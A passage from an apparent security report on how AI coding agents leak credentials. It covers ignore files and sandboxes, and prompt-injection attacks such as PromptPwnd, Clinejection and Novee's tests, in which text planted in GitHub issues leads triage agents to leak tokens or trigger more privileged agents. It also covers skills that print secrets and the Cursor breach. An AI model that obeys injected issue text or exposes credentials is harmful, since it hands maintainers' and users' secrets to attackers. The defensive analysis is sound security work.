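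The user had allowed the agent to open files listed in .gitignore, but the sandbox did not follow that setting, so the file tool could read files that the terminal could not. This was the reverse of PromptArmor's case. One workaround was to disable the .gitignore entries between commits, but a developer who forgot to restore them could then commit a secret. Another was to move entries into .gitignore files in subfolders, which the sandbox did not check.

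Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, avoids this with separate lists. Its *Ignoring files* documentation recommends .gitignore for clutter and .agentsignore for secrets. By default, Docker's agent leaves files listed in .gitignore out of its searches but can still open them. Its file tools do not open anything listed in .agentsignore, but a terminal command still can, and the documentation states that the file "is not a sandbox".

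The table compares the rules as the vendors document them, except for Antigravity, where the evidence comes from PromptArmor's test and the user's complaint.

| Rule | Built-in file tools | Terminal without a sandbox | Terminal in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: .cursorignore | Blocks the file | Does not block it | Blocks it if the project uses Git |
| Claude Code: .claudeignore | No effect | No effect | No effect |
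| Claude Code: deny rule on reading | Blocks the file, with a "best-effort" attempt for searches | Blocks recognised commands that name the file | Blocks it |
| Antigravity: .gitignore setting | Blocks the file by default | Did not block it in November 2025 | Blocks files in the main .gitignore, whatever the setting |
| Docker: .agentsignore | Blocks the file | Does not block it | Docker recommends a sandbox for a firm boundary |

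### Who has to make the boundary hold

Cursor said in these threads that it had documented the limits of .cursorignore and that users could decide which commands ran without approval. Part of this position has a good technical basis, because software cannot always tell from a command's text whether it will open a file. Users also control things that Cursor does not, such as whether the project folder contains live passwords. In the NordLayer case, no ignore rule would have corrected the instructions that sent the agent to a file full of unrelated credentials.

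Cursor's promise of a "best effort" to keep ignored files off its servers was not enough for some customers. In *Excluding files from AI*, Kellermann asked whether the wording meant there was no guarantee. Staff confirmed that it did, and Kellermann said this ruled the editor out for his company. In *Controlling LLM Context Exposure in Cursor*, a user whose company had files that must never reach the model reported that Cursor generated commands that could read them, sometimes unprompted while inspecting other output.

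Their expectation was reasonable, because a developer who adds .env to an AI tool's ignore list wants the tool not to read that file and has no reason to care which component does the reading. Staff partly agreed, saying that ideally the model would not try to open ignored files through the terminal. But improving the model's behavior would only make such attempts less frequent, and Cursor's sandbox showed that the company could enforce the list on terminal commands.

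The user who discovered the Git condition accepted the technical reason for it but objected that Cursor gave no warning. He suggested that the sandbox should not start if it could not enforce the ignore list, and should show a message explaining how to fix the problem. Claude Code has a similar option for when its sandbox cannot start, but it is off by default.

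## December 2025 to August 2026: agents in build pipelines with release credentials

In most of the earlier cases, a person started the agent and could have watched it work. An agent in a build pipeline starts automatically, often with nobody present to answer a permission prompt. It may also run close to the credentials developers use to release software to millions of people.

### What a pipeline holds and who can see it

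On GitHub, developers describe automated jobs in configuration files called workflows. Each workflow has a trigger, such as a new pull request, a comment or a set time. When the trigger occurs, GitHub runs the job on a runner, which Microsoft (2026) describes as a temporary virtual machine or, in some cases, a computer the project operates itself.

The runner may hold a GitHub token for the repository, logins for cloud services and tokens for publishing packages. A job that uses an agent also needs a key for the model provider. Publishing tokens are especially valuable to an attacker because they can be used to release a new version of a program in the developers' name, and many users' computers install new versions automatically.

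Outsiders can usually read the logs of these jobs in a public repository, which lets contributors see why a test failed on their proposed change. The workflow files are public too, so an attacker can learn in advance which tools an agent has and where its output goes.

GitHub masks text it recognises as a credential in logs, issues and pull requests, but it may miss an altered copy, even one a person could easily restore. In a Microsoft test, a model altered an API key before printing it, and GitHub's scanner missed it. Masking therefore works well against accidents, such as a test that prints its settings, but an attacker who can instruct a model can ask it for an altered copy. Debug output from agent skills can also expose keys.

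### When anyone can write to the agent

Build pipelines traditionally ran fixed commands. A stranger could open an issue, but a job would treat the text as data, for example by labeling the issue. To make the pipeline do something else, an attacker generally had to get code into the project or take over a maintainer's account, so projects focused on controlling who could change the code.

Maintainers of popular projects receive more issues than they can easily read, and many began using agents to sort, or triage, them. The agent has to read each issue, and anyone with a GitHub account can write one, so a stranger can send a prompt injection to a process that holds credentials. Opening an issue can be enough to start the agent in a triage pipeline, whereas in the GitHub MCP attack of May 2025 the owner had to ask an agent to look at the issues.

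### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security firm Aikido named this pattern PromptPwnd. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes workflows on GitHub and GitLab that put outsiders' text into a model's prompt while giving the agent powerful tokens and tools for running commands or editing issues. The affected products were Gemini CLI, the GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex (ready-made packages for running these agents in a workflow), and GitHub's AI Inference.

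The triage agent in Google's repository for Gemini CLI had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token with write access. Aikido's researchers tested an attack in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. They opened an issue that reported a broken login button and contained instructions for the agent. The agent edited the issue to include the Gemini key and the GitHub token, which anyone could have read in a public repository. Google fixed its workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

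Google's developers had the workflow pass the issue to the job through environment variables to prevent an older type of attack, in which the shell runs commands hidden in an issue's title. This did not protect against prompt injection because the model still had to read the text.

The GitHub actions for Claude Code and Codex had a safer default. They ran only if the person who triggered them had write access to the repository, but a project could turn this requirement off. Aikido found that an outsider could then almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token through Claude Code. With Codex, the project would also have had to weaken a second protection. Even under the default, a stranger's text can still pose a risk, because a maintainer may ask the agent to look at a stranger's issue.

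Aikido says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies but does not name them. Daelman acknowledges that researchers had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows. Aikido sells a scanner for such configurations, though it also released free detection rules that others can use to check its claim. According to CyberScoop, Daelman considered this the first evidence that the problem could affect real software projects on platforms like GitHub. The demonstration on Google's workflow supports that.

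Anthropic already knew of a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the researcher Guan submitted a technique to Anthropic in October 2025, and that Anthropic confirmed it could steal GitHub tokens and paid him $100 in November. GitHub and Google later paid him for related findings in their agents. Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation, but none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so a project that relied on advisories to learn about dangerous configurations would have received no warning.

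### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, after Aikido had published its findings, Cline's team added a job to its GitHub repository that ran Claude to triage every new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger the job, and the agent could run terminal commands.

#### The researcher's finding

Khan (2026) reports in *Clinejection* that he found the flaw later that month. He tested it on a copy of the repository with his own API key, and Claude ran his command in every attempt.

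The triage job directly exposed only two secrets, the Anthropic key and a GitHub token that could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The publishing tokens belonged to a separate job that released a test version of Cline every night.

The two jobs shared a cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded libraries so that jobs do not have to fetch them each time. An attacker who controlled the triage job could put altered files in the cache. The nightly job, which held the publishing tokens, would then load those files, allowing the attacker to run commands in that job.

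These tokens had different names from the ones for production releases, but this didn't protect Cline because they carried the same publishing rights. The two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tied each token to a publisher rather than to a particular extension, and Cline used the same publisher account for its test and production versions. On npm, both versions of the command-line program were part of the same package.

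Khan reported the flaw through GitHub's private reporting system and by email on 1 January 2026. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. He published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage job within 30 minutes.

#### The later misuse

Someone else had probably reached Cline's pipeline before Khan published his findings. In Cline's public logs, Khan noticed unusual failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. They resembled traces left by a tool he had released earlier to demonstrate cache attacks. He could not confirm that the intruder had entered through the triage agent, but he thought this was the most obvious route. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's publicly visible test material before Khan announced the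 flaw, and used the triage agent to steal the credentials.

On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all its publishing tokens, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the team checked the result on an npm management page, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one.

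At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The new version also installed OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token.

The security firm StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the package did not start its background service. Cline found that the program itself was identical to the previous version and said nobody had taken user data.

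An attacker is confirmed to have stolen and used the credential. Users came to little harm, mainly because of what the attacker chose to install. The attacker could have used the token to publish a program that stole passwords, as the attackers in the s1ngularity case did. Cline's editor extension, which had reached 5 million installations, was unaffected because the team had correctly replaced the tokens for both extension stores on 9 February.

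Khan took a risk by publishing before a fix existed, because doing so told other attackers about an open flaw. But Cline acted only after he published, and it called its slow response to his report "unacceptable". The suspicious failures had begun nine days before he published. If they mark when the tokens were stolen, keeping the flaw secret would have left the attacker with all of them for longer.

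Cline has since removed its AI triage jobs and stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials. When it replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. Rizwan writes that giving a model terminal access while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Gaps in Claude Code's GitHub action

Cline had turned off the write-access requirement, but the requirement itself was not always reliable. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes a fault in how Claude Code's GitHub action checked users' permissions. Anthropic's repository for the action also used the vulnerable workflow, so an attacker could potentially have altered the action and affected every project that relied on it.

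Microsoft found another gap and reported it on 29 April 2026. Anthropic knew that letting outsiders trigger the action was dangerous, so in such jobs it removed credentials from the environment of terminal commands. As with ignore files, this protection did not cover every way of reading the secret, and the agent's built-in file tool could still read the Anthropic API key from the runner. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant system files in version 2.1.128 on 5 May.

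Microsoft had started this research after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, someone opened an issue in a copy of a large documentation project that presented an attack as a feature request. The agent added hidden code to a page and opened a pull request. If a maintainer had accepted it, the page could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test attacks before trying them elsewhere.

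### Novee's tests on the vendors' own repositories

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in the vendors' own GitHub repositories with the default configurations, which made it harder for a vendor to blame a leak on the customer's settings. Each attack began with text in a GitHub issue. The findings became public in late July 2026, and Meged presented the full attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August.

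The table combines the accounts in Underhill's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) and Witts's *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026).

| Agent | What Meged reached | Fixes | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Commands and files on the runner, GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Three rounds | Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number to the last flaw |
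| Gemini CLI | Pipeline credentials, which could have let an attacker tamper with the software | One redesign | Google rated the flaw 10.0 out of 10 and changed what the agent trusts in automated runs |
| Codex | The instructions for a later, more privileged stage of the workflow | One reorganisation | OpenAI split the workflow into isolated jobs and documented the instruction file as untrusted input |

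#### Three rounds with Anthropic

Meged's first attack on Claude Code ran arbitrary commands on the runner, despite 23 security checks on commands. Anthropic then removed the agent's terminal access, but Meged could still extract secrets using read commands that Claude Code approved automatically. After the next fix, he extracted them through public download counters on Hugging Face.

The last flaw, CVE-2026-54316, was the unprompted access to Hugging Face pages mentioned earlier. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) rates it 6.0 out of 10 (medium severity) and dates its publication to 23 June. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) listed no known exploitation that day. The rating covers only this way of sending data out, not the earlier ability to run commands, so a reader who looked up the CVE would see a small part of what Meged found.

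According to Anthropic's advisory, reproduced by GitLab, a reliable attack required a way to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context. This is an obstacle on a developer's own computer, but any GitHub user may be able to do it in a pipeline that processes public issues. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) quotes Meged as saying that Anthropic's fixes "weren't inadequate or lazy". Each fix closed the hole he had reported but also showed him where to look next. Anthropic paid him bounties throughout and, in his view, treated him well. He objected that paying for each flaw separately can make a problem look solved when the underlying weakness remains.

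He attributed that weakness to the way separate decisions combine. Claude Code might approve a command because it only reads a file, and the pipeline might publish the command's output by default. Each decision seems reasonable alone, but together they publish any secret in the file. Amazon Q's category of read-only commands had failed for a similar reason in 2025.

#### Google and OpenAI

Google's workflow used the security settings its documentation recommended for untrusted input. Meged found that the software did not enforce one of the restrictions when the agent acted. He also reached credentials that the pipeline was supposed to hide from the agent's commands.

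Google published its advisory on 24 April 2026, and OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) lists the severity as 10.0. According to the advisory text in GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the fix included a "breaking change" to how the agent decides which folders to trust when it runs unattended. Google warned that the fix might affect existing pipelines. Meged preferred this change to a series of small patches because it addressed the shared cause, but customers had to check their workflows and perhaps rewrite them. Google later deprecated Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

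OpenAI's workflow ran Codex in two stages that shared a folder. The first stage read the public issue and could write to the standing instructions in AGENTS.md. The second stage, which had more access, loaded that file as trusted. An attacker could therefore use the first stage to write instructions for the second.

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, but Underhill warns that companies with similar multi-stage Codex workflows may still be vulnerable. OpenAI reorganised the jobs in its own repository, but a company that built its pipeline the same way has to reorganise its own jobs.

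These were demonstrations, carried out on the vendors' actual repositories as well as on copies. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's pipeline exposed secrets. Meged's job is building agents for automated security testing, so his employer has a commercial interest in such findings, but all three vendors changed their software or workflows in response.

### Keeping public text away from release credentials

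#### Jobs without credentials

A project can refuse to run an agent for anyone without write access, as the Claude Code and Codex actions do by default. This prevents strangers from starting the agent directly, but it also keeps the agent from sorting strangers' issues as they arrive, the job many projects wanted it for.

The project could instead run the agent for everyone but keep credentials out of the job. This is hard to do completely because an agent that uses a hosted model needs a key for the provider. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, which limit the damage from a stolen key. A proxy outside the runner could also add the key to requests so that the agent never has it, much as Anthropic's masking option does on a developer's computer.

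Removing credentials from a job is also not enough if the job can leave files for a more privileged one, as Cline's triage job could. Projects therefore have to check what each job can write as well as which secrets it holds.

#### Short-lived tokens

Cline replaced its stored npm token with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a system in which the registry verifies that a release comes from the project's pipeline. The pipeline no longer stores a long-lived token that someone could steal and use a week later. Nx had made a similar change after s1ngularity. Each new Cline version also comes with a signed record of the source code and the pipeline run that produced it, so users can spot a release that lacks one.

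This would have prevented the release on 17 February, when the attacker used a token exposed before 9 February. It would not necessarily have stopped an attacker who controlled the nightly job while it ran, because that job had permission to publish. The signed record might then have shown a genuine pipeline run even though the attacker had altered the files.

Plate points out that projects adopting the new method also need to disable publishing with traditional tokens. Otherwise, someone can still release a new version with an old, forgotten token.

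#### Separating reading from publishing

Microsoft recommends a version of the two-of-three rule discussed earlier, in which the third ability includes changing things as well as sending data out. Even a simple triage agent can break the rule if it reads a stranger's issue, holds a GitHub token and uses the token to add a label.

A project can divide this work between two jobs. In the first, the agent reads the issue without a GitHub token and returns one label from a fixed list. In the second, an ordinary program checks that the label is on the list and applies it. A hostile issue could still make the agent choose the wrong label, but the agent would have no GitHub token to leak and could not pass instructions to the second job. The method suits sorting issues better than replying to them, because a program cannot easily check free text for hidden instructions or an altered copy of a secret.

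Khan recommends that jobs with publishing credentials not use shared caches, even if each build takes a few minutes longer. He also advises projects to publish test versions under a separate name and account, so that a token stolen from the nightly job cannot release the normal version.

Splitting work between two agents does not help if one can start the other. Adversa AI's *Top AI coding agent security resources* (2026) summarises such a case in Google's repository for ADK, its kit for building agents. Anyone could supply text to a triage agent with limited rights, but only maintainers were supposed to start a second, more powerful agent. Researchers planted text in a pull request that led the triage agent to post a comment, which started the second agent. The permission check accepted the comment because the project's own agent had posted it, even though an outsider had determined what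 it said.

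## 2026: credentials kept in tool output and session records

In the build-pipeline cases, attackers took credentials while a job was running, but a credential can also leak long after an agent has finished using it. Suppose a user asks an agent for tomorrow's appointments, and the agent runs a script that logs in to a calendar service with a token, as the user intended. The script prints the appointments, but it also prints the token, because its developer once wanted to check that the login worked. The printed text enters the model's context, goes to the provider if the model is hosted, and stays in the session record.

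No access control failed here. As with the test program in the earlier .env example, the user wanted the script to run, and the script needed the credential.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, published in April 2026, measured how often skills, the packages of instructions and scripts described earlier, leak credentials. A breach at Cursor in October and November showed what an attacker can do with credentials in old session records.

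### How the researchers tested 17,022 skills

A skill's instructions are in a text file, which the agent's software adds to the model's context. The model runs the skill's scripts when it needs them. People share skills through code repositories and online marketplaces, which don't systematically check how a skill handles credentials.

The researchers randomly sampled one in ten skills from SkillsMP, a marketplace that had 170,226 current and past skills on 12 February 2026. They counted a credential as leaked if a skill exposed it to any recipient or channel that the skill had not declared and did not need. For example, a calendar skill can send its token to the calendar service, but printing the token counts as a leak.

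They narrowed the sample in four steps:

1. A search for key formats and words such as "token" and "password" matched 8,679 skills.
2. A closer analysis left 3,156. In the text files, the researchers looked for credentials mentioned near words for sending or storing them, and for wording typical of prompt injection or social engineering. In the code, they looked for credentials passed to functions that print text, write files or contact other computers.
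3. They ran each remaining skill in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, which carried markers so that any leak could be traced. Each skill had three runs with an ordinary request and three in which the material it read contained a hostile instruction. Signs of a leak in two ordinary runs or one hostile run were enough for a closer look, which left 1,427 skills.
4. Three of the researchers independently compared each skill's behaviour with its description. They judged 907 skills harmless, 437 vulnerable through carelessness and 83 malicious.

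The sample contained 520 affected skills (3.1%), with 1,708 separate issues. If the rest of the marketplace resembled the sample, about 5,200 of its skills would have had such a problem.

The last step removed almost two-thirds of the skills that the automated tests had flagged. A skill that sends a key to the service it was made for looks much like one that steals the key, so the researchers had to read the descriptions to tell them apart.

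### Debug output

While testing a script, developers often add statements that print its internal values. When they run the script themselves, the output appears in a terminal window that nobody else sees. An agent's software captures this output and passes it to the model, which has no other access to the script's results. If a developer forgets to remove a statement that prints a credential, the credential enters the model's context every time the agent runs the script.

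The paper gives an example from a skill for Google Workspace, Google's office software. In slightly shortened form, the code is:

```javascript
console.log(JSON.stringify({
  access_token: tokens.access_token,
  refresh_token: tokens.refresh_token
}));
```

The code prints two credentials, an access token that gives access to the user's account and a refresh token that lets a program get new access tokens when the old one expires. The model needs neither to continue, so the code could have printed "login succeeded" instead.

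Printed output of this kind accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%) that the researchers attributed to carelessness. The share falls to 59% if the 337 issues in malicious skills are included.

The researchers warn that someone could ask the agent to show the tokens in its output. On a personal laptop, though, the person asking normally owns the tokens. An outsider would need a prompt injection, access to the session record, or access to a shared agent. Most of these findings therefore show that secrets reached the model and its provider, not that a stranger obtained them.

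The paper also describes 466 of the 520 affected skills (89.6%) as leaking credentials during normal execution. This is hard to reconcile with its test results, in which 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs. The researchers classified those 237 as vulnerable because they leaked when they read a hostile instruction.

### Other ways skills leaked credentials

The paper sorts the careless leaks into four patterns. Some skills had more than one.

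| Pattern | Issues | Skills | Where the credential ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | 1,007 | 352 | In the model's context and often the session record |
| Credentials written into the skill | 249 | 107 | In the published files, where anyone can read them |
| Credentials passed insecurely | 110 | 77 | In command lines or web addresses, which other programs may see or log |
| Leftover files | 5 | 5 | In temporary files, caches or command histories |

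A credential written into a skill usually belongs to the developer who published it. One web-scraping skill contained its developer's login cookies, and every copy of the skill sent them with its requests. In about 72% of the skills in this group, the project's history showed signs that the developer had used an AI coding tool. The researchers suggest that these tools spread bad habits. To support this claim, they would need to compare these skills with skills that contain no credentials, because developers may use AI to write most skills.

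Leftover files were rare but could be serious. A skill for packaging Mac software wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that other programs could usually read. Anyone who copied the key could have signed software in the developer's name.

The 83 malicious skills were designed to leak credentials. One advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. More than a third of the 83 combined several methods, most often disguising their code and then giving the attacker remote control of the computer.

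According to the paper, 76.3% of the affected skills could be identified only by analysing the text and code together. The weather skill is an example, since sending data to a server is suspicious only if the skill's description gives no reason for it. But the figure seems high given that the problem consists mainly of print statements. The researchers found 2,847 of the 3,156 candidates by analysing the code alone. Reading both may be necessary to confirm a leak, but a developer who wants to find a printed token before publishing a skill can start with an ordinary code scanner.

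#### What the count may have missed

The true number of leaks in the sample may be higher. The detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow a credential that a script had copied into another variable. Each test run also lasted at most two minutes, and an agent may behave differently on another attempt. Deciding whether a leak was deliberate required judgement, although the three reviewers mostly agreed.

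Other marketplaces may have different rates. The researchers argue that printed output is a risk in agent frameworks generally, but they ran the skills only in Claude Code with default settings.

#### Removing the credentials

The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began to act within 48 hours and removed the malicious ones. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which a skill's files contained a credential, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people control. A developer can delete a key from the original repository but not from the forks, and so has to rotate it.

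For printed output, the paper recommends that agent software remove anything it recognises as a credential before the text reaches the model. GitHub's masking of build logs works similarly and can miss a key that a model has altered. A print statement left over from testing usually outputs the key unchanged, so a filter is much more likely to catch it. Passwords are harder to detect because they may look like ordinary words.

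### Copies on developers' computers

The session record also leaves a copy of the secret on the user's computer. Express Computer's *Developer laptops are the credential store attackers are picking through in 2026* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, in a trial of its own laptop-scanning product, found an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop. Of all the secrets found, 40% were in folders or logs belonging to AI tools.

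GitGuardian was promoting the product, and the article omits the number of laptops and how many of the secrets still worked. The figure is weak evidence about developers in general, but it suggests that a company searching for stray credentials should include its AI tools' records.

According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security firm Apiiro found secrets in chat transcripts, agent memory files and files of saved command approvals that developers had uploaded to public repositories.

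### The Cursor breach

The records stolen in the Cursor case were stored online, not on users' computers. Cursor used this storage to share data with Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Fireworks held a read-only access key, which was enough to copy the files but not to change them.

Fireworks disclosed two breaches that October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that intruders in the first breach used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. In the second, on 24 October, they entered through an outside cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' servers. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026) attributes the loss of Cursor's key to Fireworks but does not specify which breach exposed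 it.

#### From old sessions to Cursor's own systems

The attacker used the key to copy stored sessions of Cursor's coding agent, mostly from 2025. Some contained unredacted credentials, which gave access to several online services Cursor uses to run its business. In those services, the attacker could reach archived code, some customer support data, usage statistics and summaries of users' conversations with agents.

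The attacker used keys found in one set of old records to reach the support data, which also contained credentials that users had once sent to Cursor's staff.

At least some of the sessions presumably came from people who worked at Cursor, since credentials from them opened the company's internal services. When a company uses its own coding agent, its employees' keys can end up in the same records as its customers' keys.

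TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, reports that Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. Cursor cancelled the key it had given Fireworks, replaced the exposed credentials and shut down some internal services. By then, the attacker had a credential that could publish software on Cursor's extension marketplace, where users of the editor get add-ons.

#### The tampered extension

On 29 October, the attacker used that credential to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace, and users received them as normal updates. CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* gives the period as about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours.

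Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension that tried to give an attacker lasting remote access to each computer it ran on. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names would have shown the attacker which computers were worth returning to.

The remote access failed on many Macs and Windows computers because one step needed administrator rights. Macs whose owners had already turned on remote login were still vulnerable. The extension started as soon as the editor loaded it, so users did not have to open Claude Code or approve anything.

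Phorion, the security firm that discovered the extension, reported that it came from Open VSX, the public extension store that Cline had also used. According to TecnoAndroid, Cursor later investigated and found that the attacker had changed the copies in Cursor's own cache, and that Open VSX and Anthropic's genuine extension were both intact. The extension's source matters to users of Windsurf and other editors that rely on Open VSX.

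Cursor announced the problem on 30 October. It detected and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November and published its account of the breach on 13 November, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Cursor also had the attacker's server taken offline, rebuilt the marketplace and stopped sending model requests through Fireworks.

#### How many people it affected

According to Cursor's report, the copied sessions came from fewer than 0.05% of users, the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers, and at most 5,000 users received the tampered extension. The percentages are hard to picture without knowing how many users Cursor has. For every million users, 0.05% would be 500 people.

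The percentages are also a poor measure of the possible damage. The attacker used credentials from a very small share of sessions to get into Cursor's internal services and, from there, to reach thousands of other people's computers.

The figures come from Cursor, which had an interest in presenting the breach as small but also disclosed unflattering details, such as the credentials in its support records. The case is a confirmed loss because an attacker took credentials and used them.

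#### Notion's chat records

The breach at Fireworks also affected other customers. Inc. Russia reports that Uber told almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data had been stolen. The workspace company Notion lost records of conversations with its AI assistant from less than 1% of its customers' workspaces.

Notion's case shows how hard it can be to establish what a stored record contains. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026), Fireworks notified its partners of the breach on 2 November. Notion at first believed that only artificial test data had been exposed, and deleted its files at Fireworks on 3 November. It learned on 6 November that the stolen data might include real customer records, and had a final list on 8 November.

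Most of the records had no author names, workspace numbers or tool output. Leaving out tool output would have removed the most common kind of leak in the skills study. But the records kept everything users had typed, including any passwords they had pasted into questions. Notion told affected customers to replace any such credentials.

### Privacy Mode and the age of a record

The breach did not affect people who used Cursor's Privacy Mode. The stolen sessions came from users without this setting, whose sessions Cursor could keep and use to train models. Privacy Mode limits what happens to a session afterwards, but an agent can still read a password while the setting is on.

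A Cursor user without Privacy Mode could have listed .env in .cursorignore and checked every command before it ran. If a test program then printed a key, those precautions would not have affected how long Cursor kept the session or which other companies could open it.

The sessions from 2025 were almost 10 to almost 22 months old when the attacker used them. By then, a developer might have changed jobs or forgotten the project, and would have had little reason to think about a key that an agent had once read. An access token that expired after an hour would have been useless to the attacker, but a database password that nobody had changed could still have worked.

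The table compares what different measures do during a session with what they do for a stored copy that someone steals a year later.

| Measure | While the agent is working | When someone steals the record a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rule or sandbox | Can keep a secret out of the context | No effect on a secret that got into the record |
| Permission prompt | Lets the user refuse a command | No effect |
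| Cursor's Privacy Mode | The agent can still read the secret | The session was not among those stolen from Cursor |
| Filter on tool output | Removes credentials it recognises | Those credentials are not in the record |
| Short-lived token | Works normally | Has expired |
| Regular rotation | The agent needs the new credential | The old credential no longer works |

Filters and short-lived tokens help even if the user never learns that a secret leaked. Replacing a key after a leak requires someone to notice the leak, and a user who did not see the key in the test output would not know to replace it. Replacing keys on a fixed schedule doesn't require anyone to notice, but a stolen key still works until the next replacement.

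Deleting every session immediately is rarely practical, because users may want to continue an earlier conversation and investigators need the logs. A company can still reduce the risk by removing credentials before storing sessions, deleting old sessions, and not sharing sessions with suppliers that don't need them. Network Security Magazine also recommends giving AI suppliers tightly restricted keys and monitoring how those keys are used.

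### Attackers looking for agents' files

On 24 November 2026, the internet monitoring company Infrawatch reported that attackers had begun searching for agents' credentials. According to a summary of its findings by 一色 (Isshiki), a section editor at the Japanese technology site @IT, automated scanners now routinely look for files that hold credentials for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, OpenCode, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen, much as they look for known flaws in websites.

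Infrawatch analysed 128 intrusions in which attackers used AI, and 8,105 computers running autonomous attack software. One attacker built a tool to take over coding agents whose control pages were open to the internet. The tool changed an agent's settings so that the agent connected to a fake model service on the attacker's server.

From then on, the agent sent its context to the attacker instead of the real provider. The attacker could see the files and command output the agent handled, and collected 77 credentials. One of the Claude Code flaws that Check Point found in 2025 also involved a setting that redirected requests. Check Point's researchers tested that flaw themselves, while Infrawatch found an attacker using the technique.

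The attacker is confirmed to have collected the 77 credentials, but the consequences are unknown. Isshiki notes that Infrawatch did not disclose which products the attacker had targeted or whether anyone later used the credentials. The owners could have prevented the collection by keeping the control pages off the public internet or requiring a login.

The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, also saw scanners searching for the configuration and credential files of AI coding assistants and for MCP servers that required no login.

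Other measurements suggest that these searches were still a small part of credential theft. The security firm VulnCheck runs decoy servers that record attacks. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports the firm's results for January to November 2026. Requests for .env files came from 2,840 internet addresses, while no coding agent's credential file was requested by more than five.

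The two findings are compatible because a single address can scan much of the internet, and VulnCheck counted only requests that tried to exploit a known software flaw. But VulnCheck's figures show that attackers put far more effort into looking for ordinary environment files than for agents' files.

Attackers are increasingly interested in keys for AI services. VulnCheck first saw them looking for these keys in May and had recorded 1,756 attempts by November, most often for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. A thief can use a stolen key to run models at its owner's expense. TecnoAndroid reports that secrets stolen from the hosting company Railway during a wave of attacks that Wiz named "Black October" led to about €640,000 in fraudulent charges.

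These scanners can only fetch files that a server makes available, so they cannot normally reach a session record on a laptop. They may find the record if a developer copies the whole project folder, including the agent's hidden files, to a public web server.

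## 2026: a file of saved approvals that carried passwords into public repositories

Developers sometimes publish an agent's hidden files without noticing when they upload a project to GitHub. In November 2026, the security firms Apiiro and GitGuardian each counted credentials exposed through one Claude Code settings file. The file lists actions that the user has permanently allowed, including terminal commands. Claude Code had saved these commands word for word, and some contained passwords.

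The permission prompt is meant to let users stop harmful commands. In these cases, a user could correctly judge a command harmless, approve it, and still end up with a password in a file that later became public.

### How an approval stores a password

According to iTnews, if the user answers a permission prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in .claude/settings.local.json, a file inside the project folder. The rule can be a pattern that covers many commands or the exact text of one command. An exact rule includes any credential in the command, in plain text.

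This invented file follows an example in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=dummy-password psql -h db.example.com -U app -c 'SELECT 1')"
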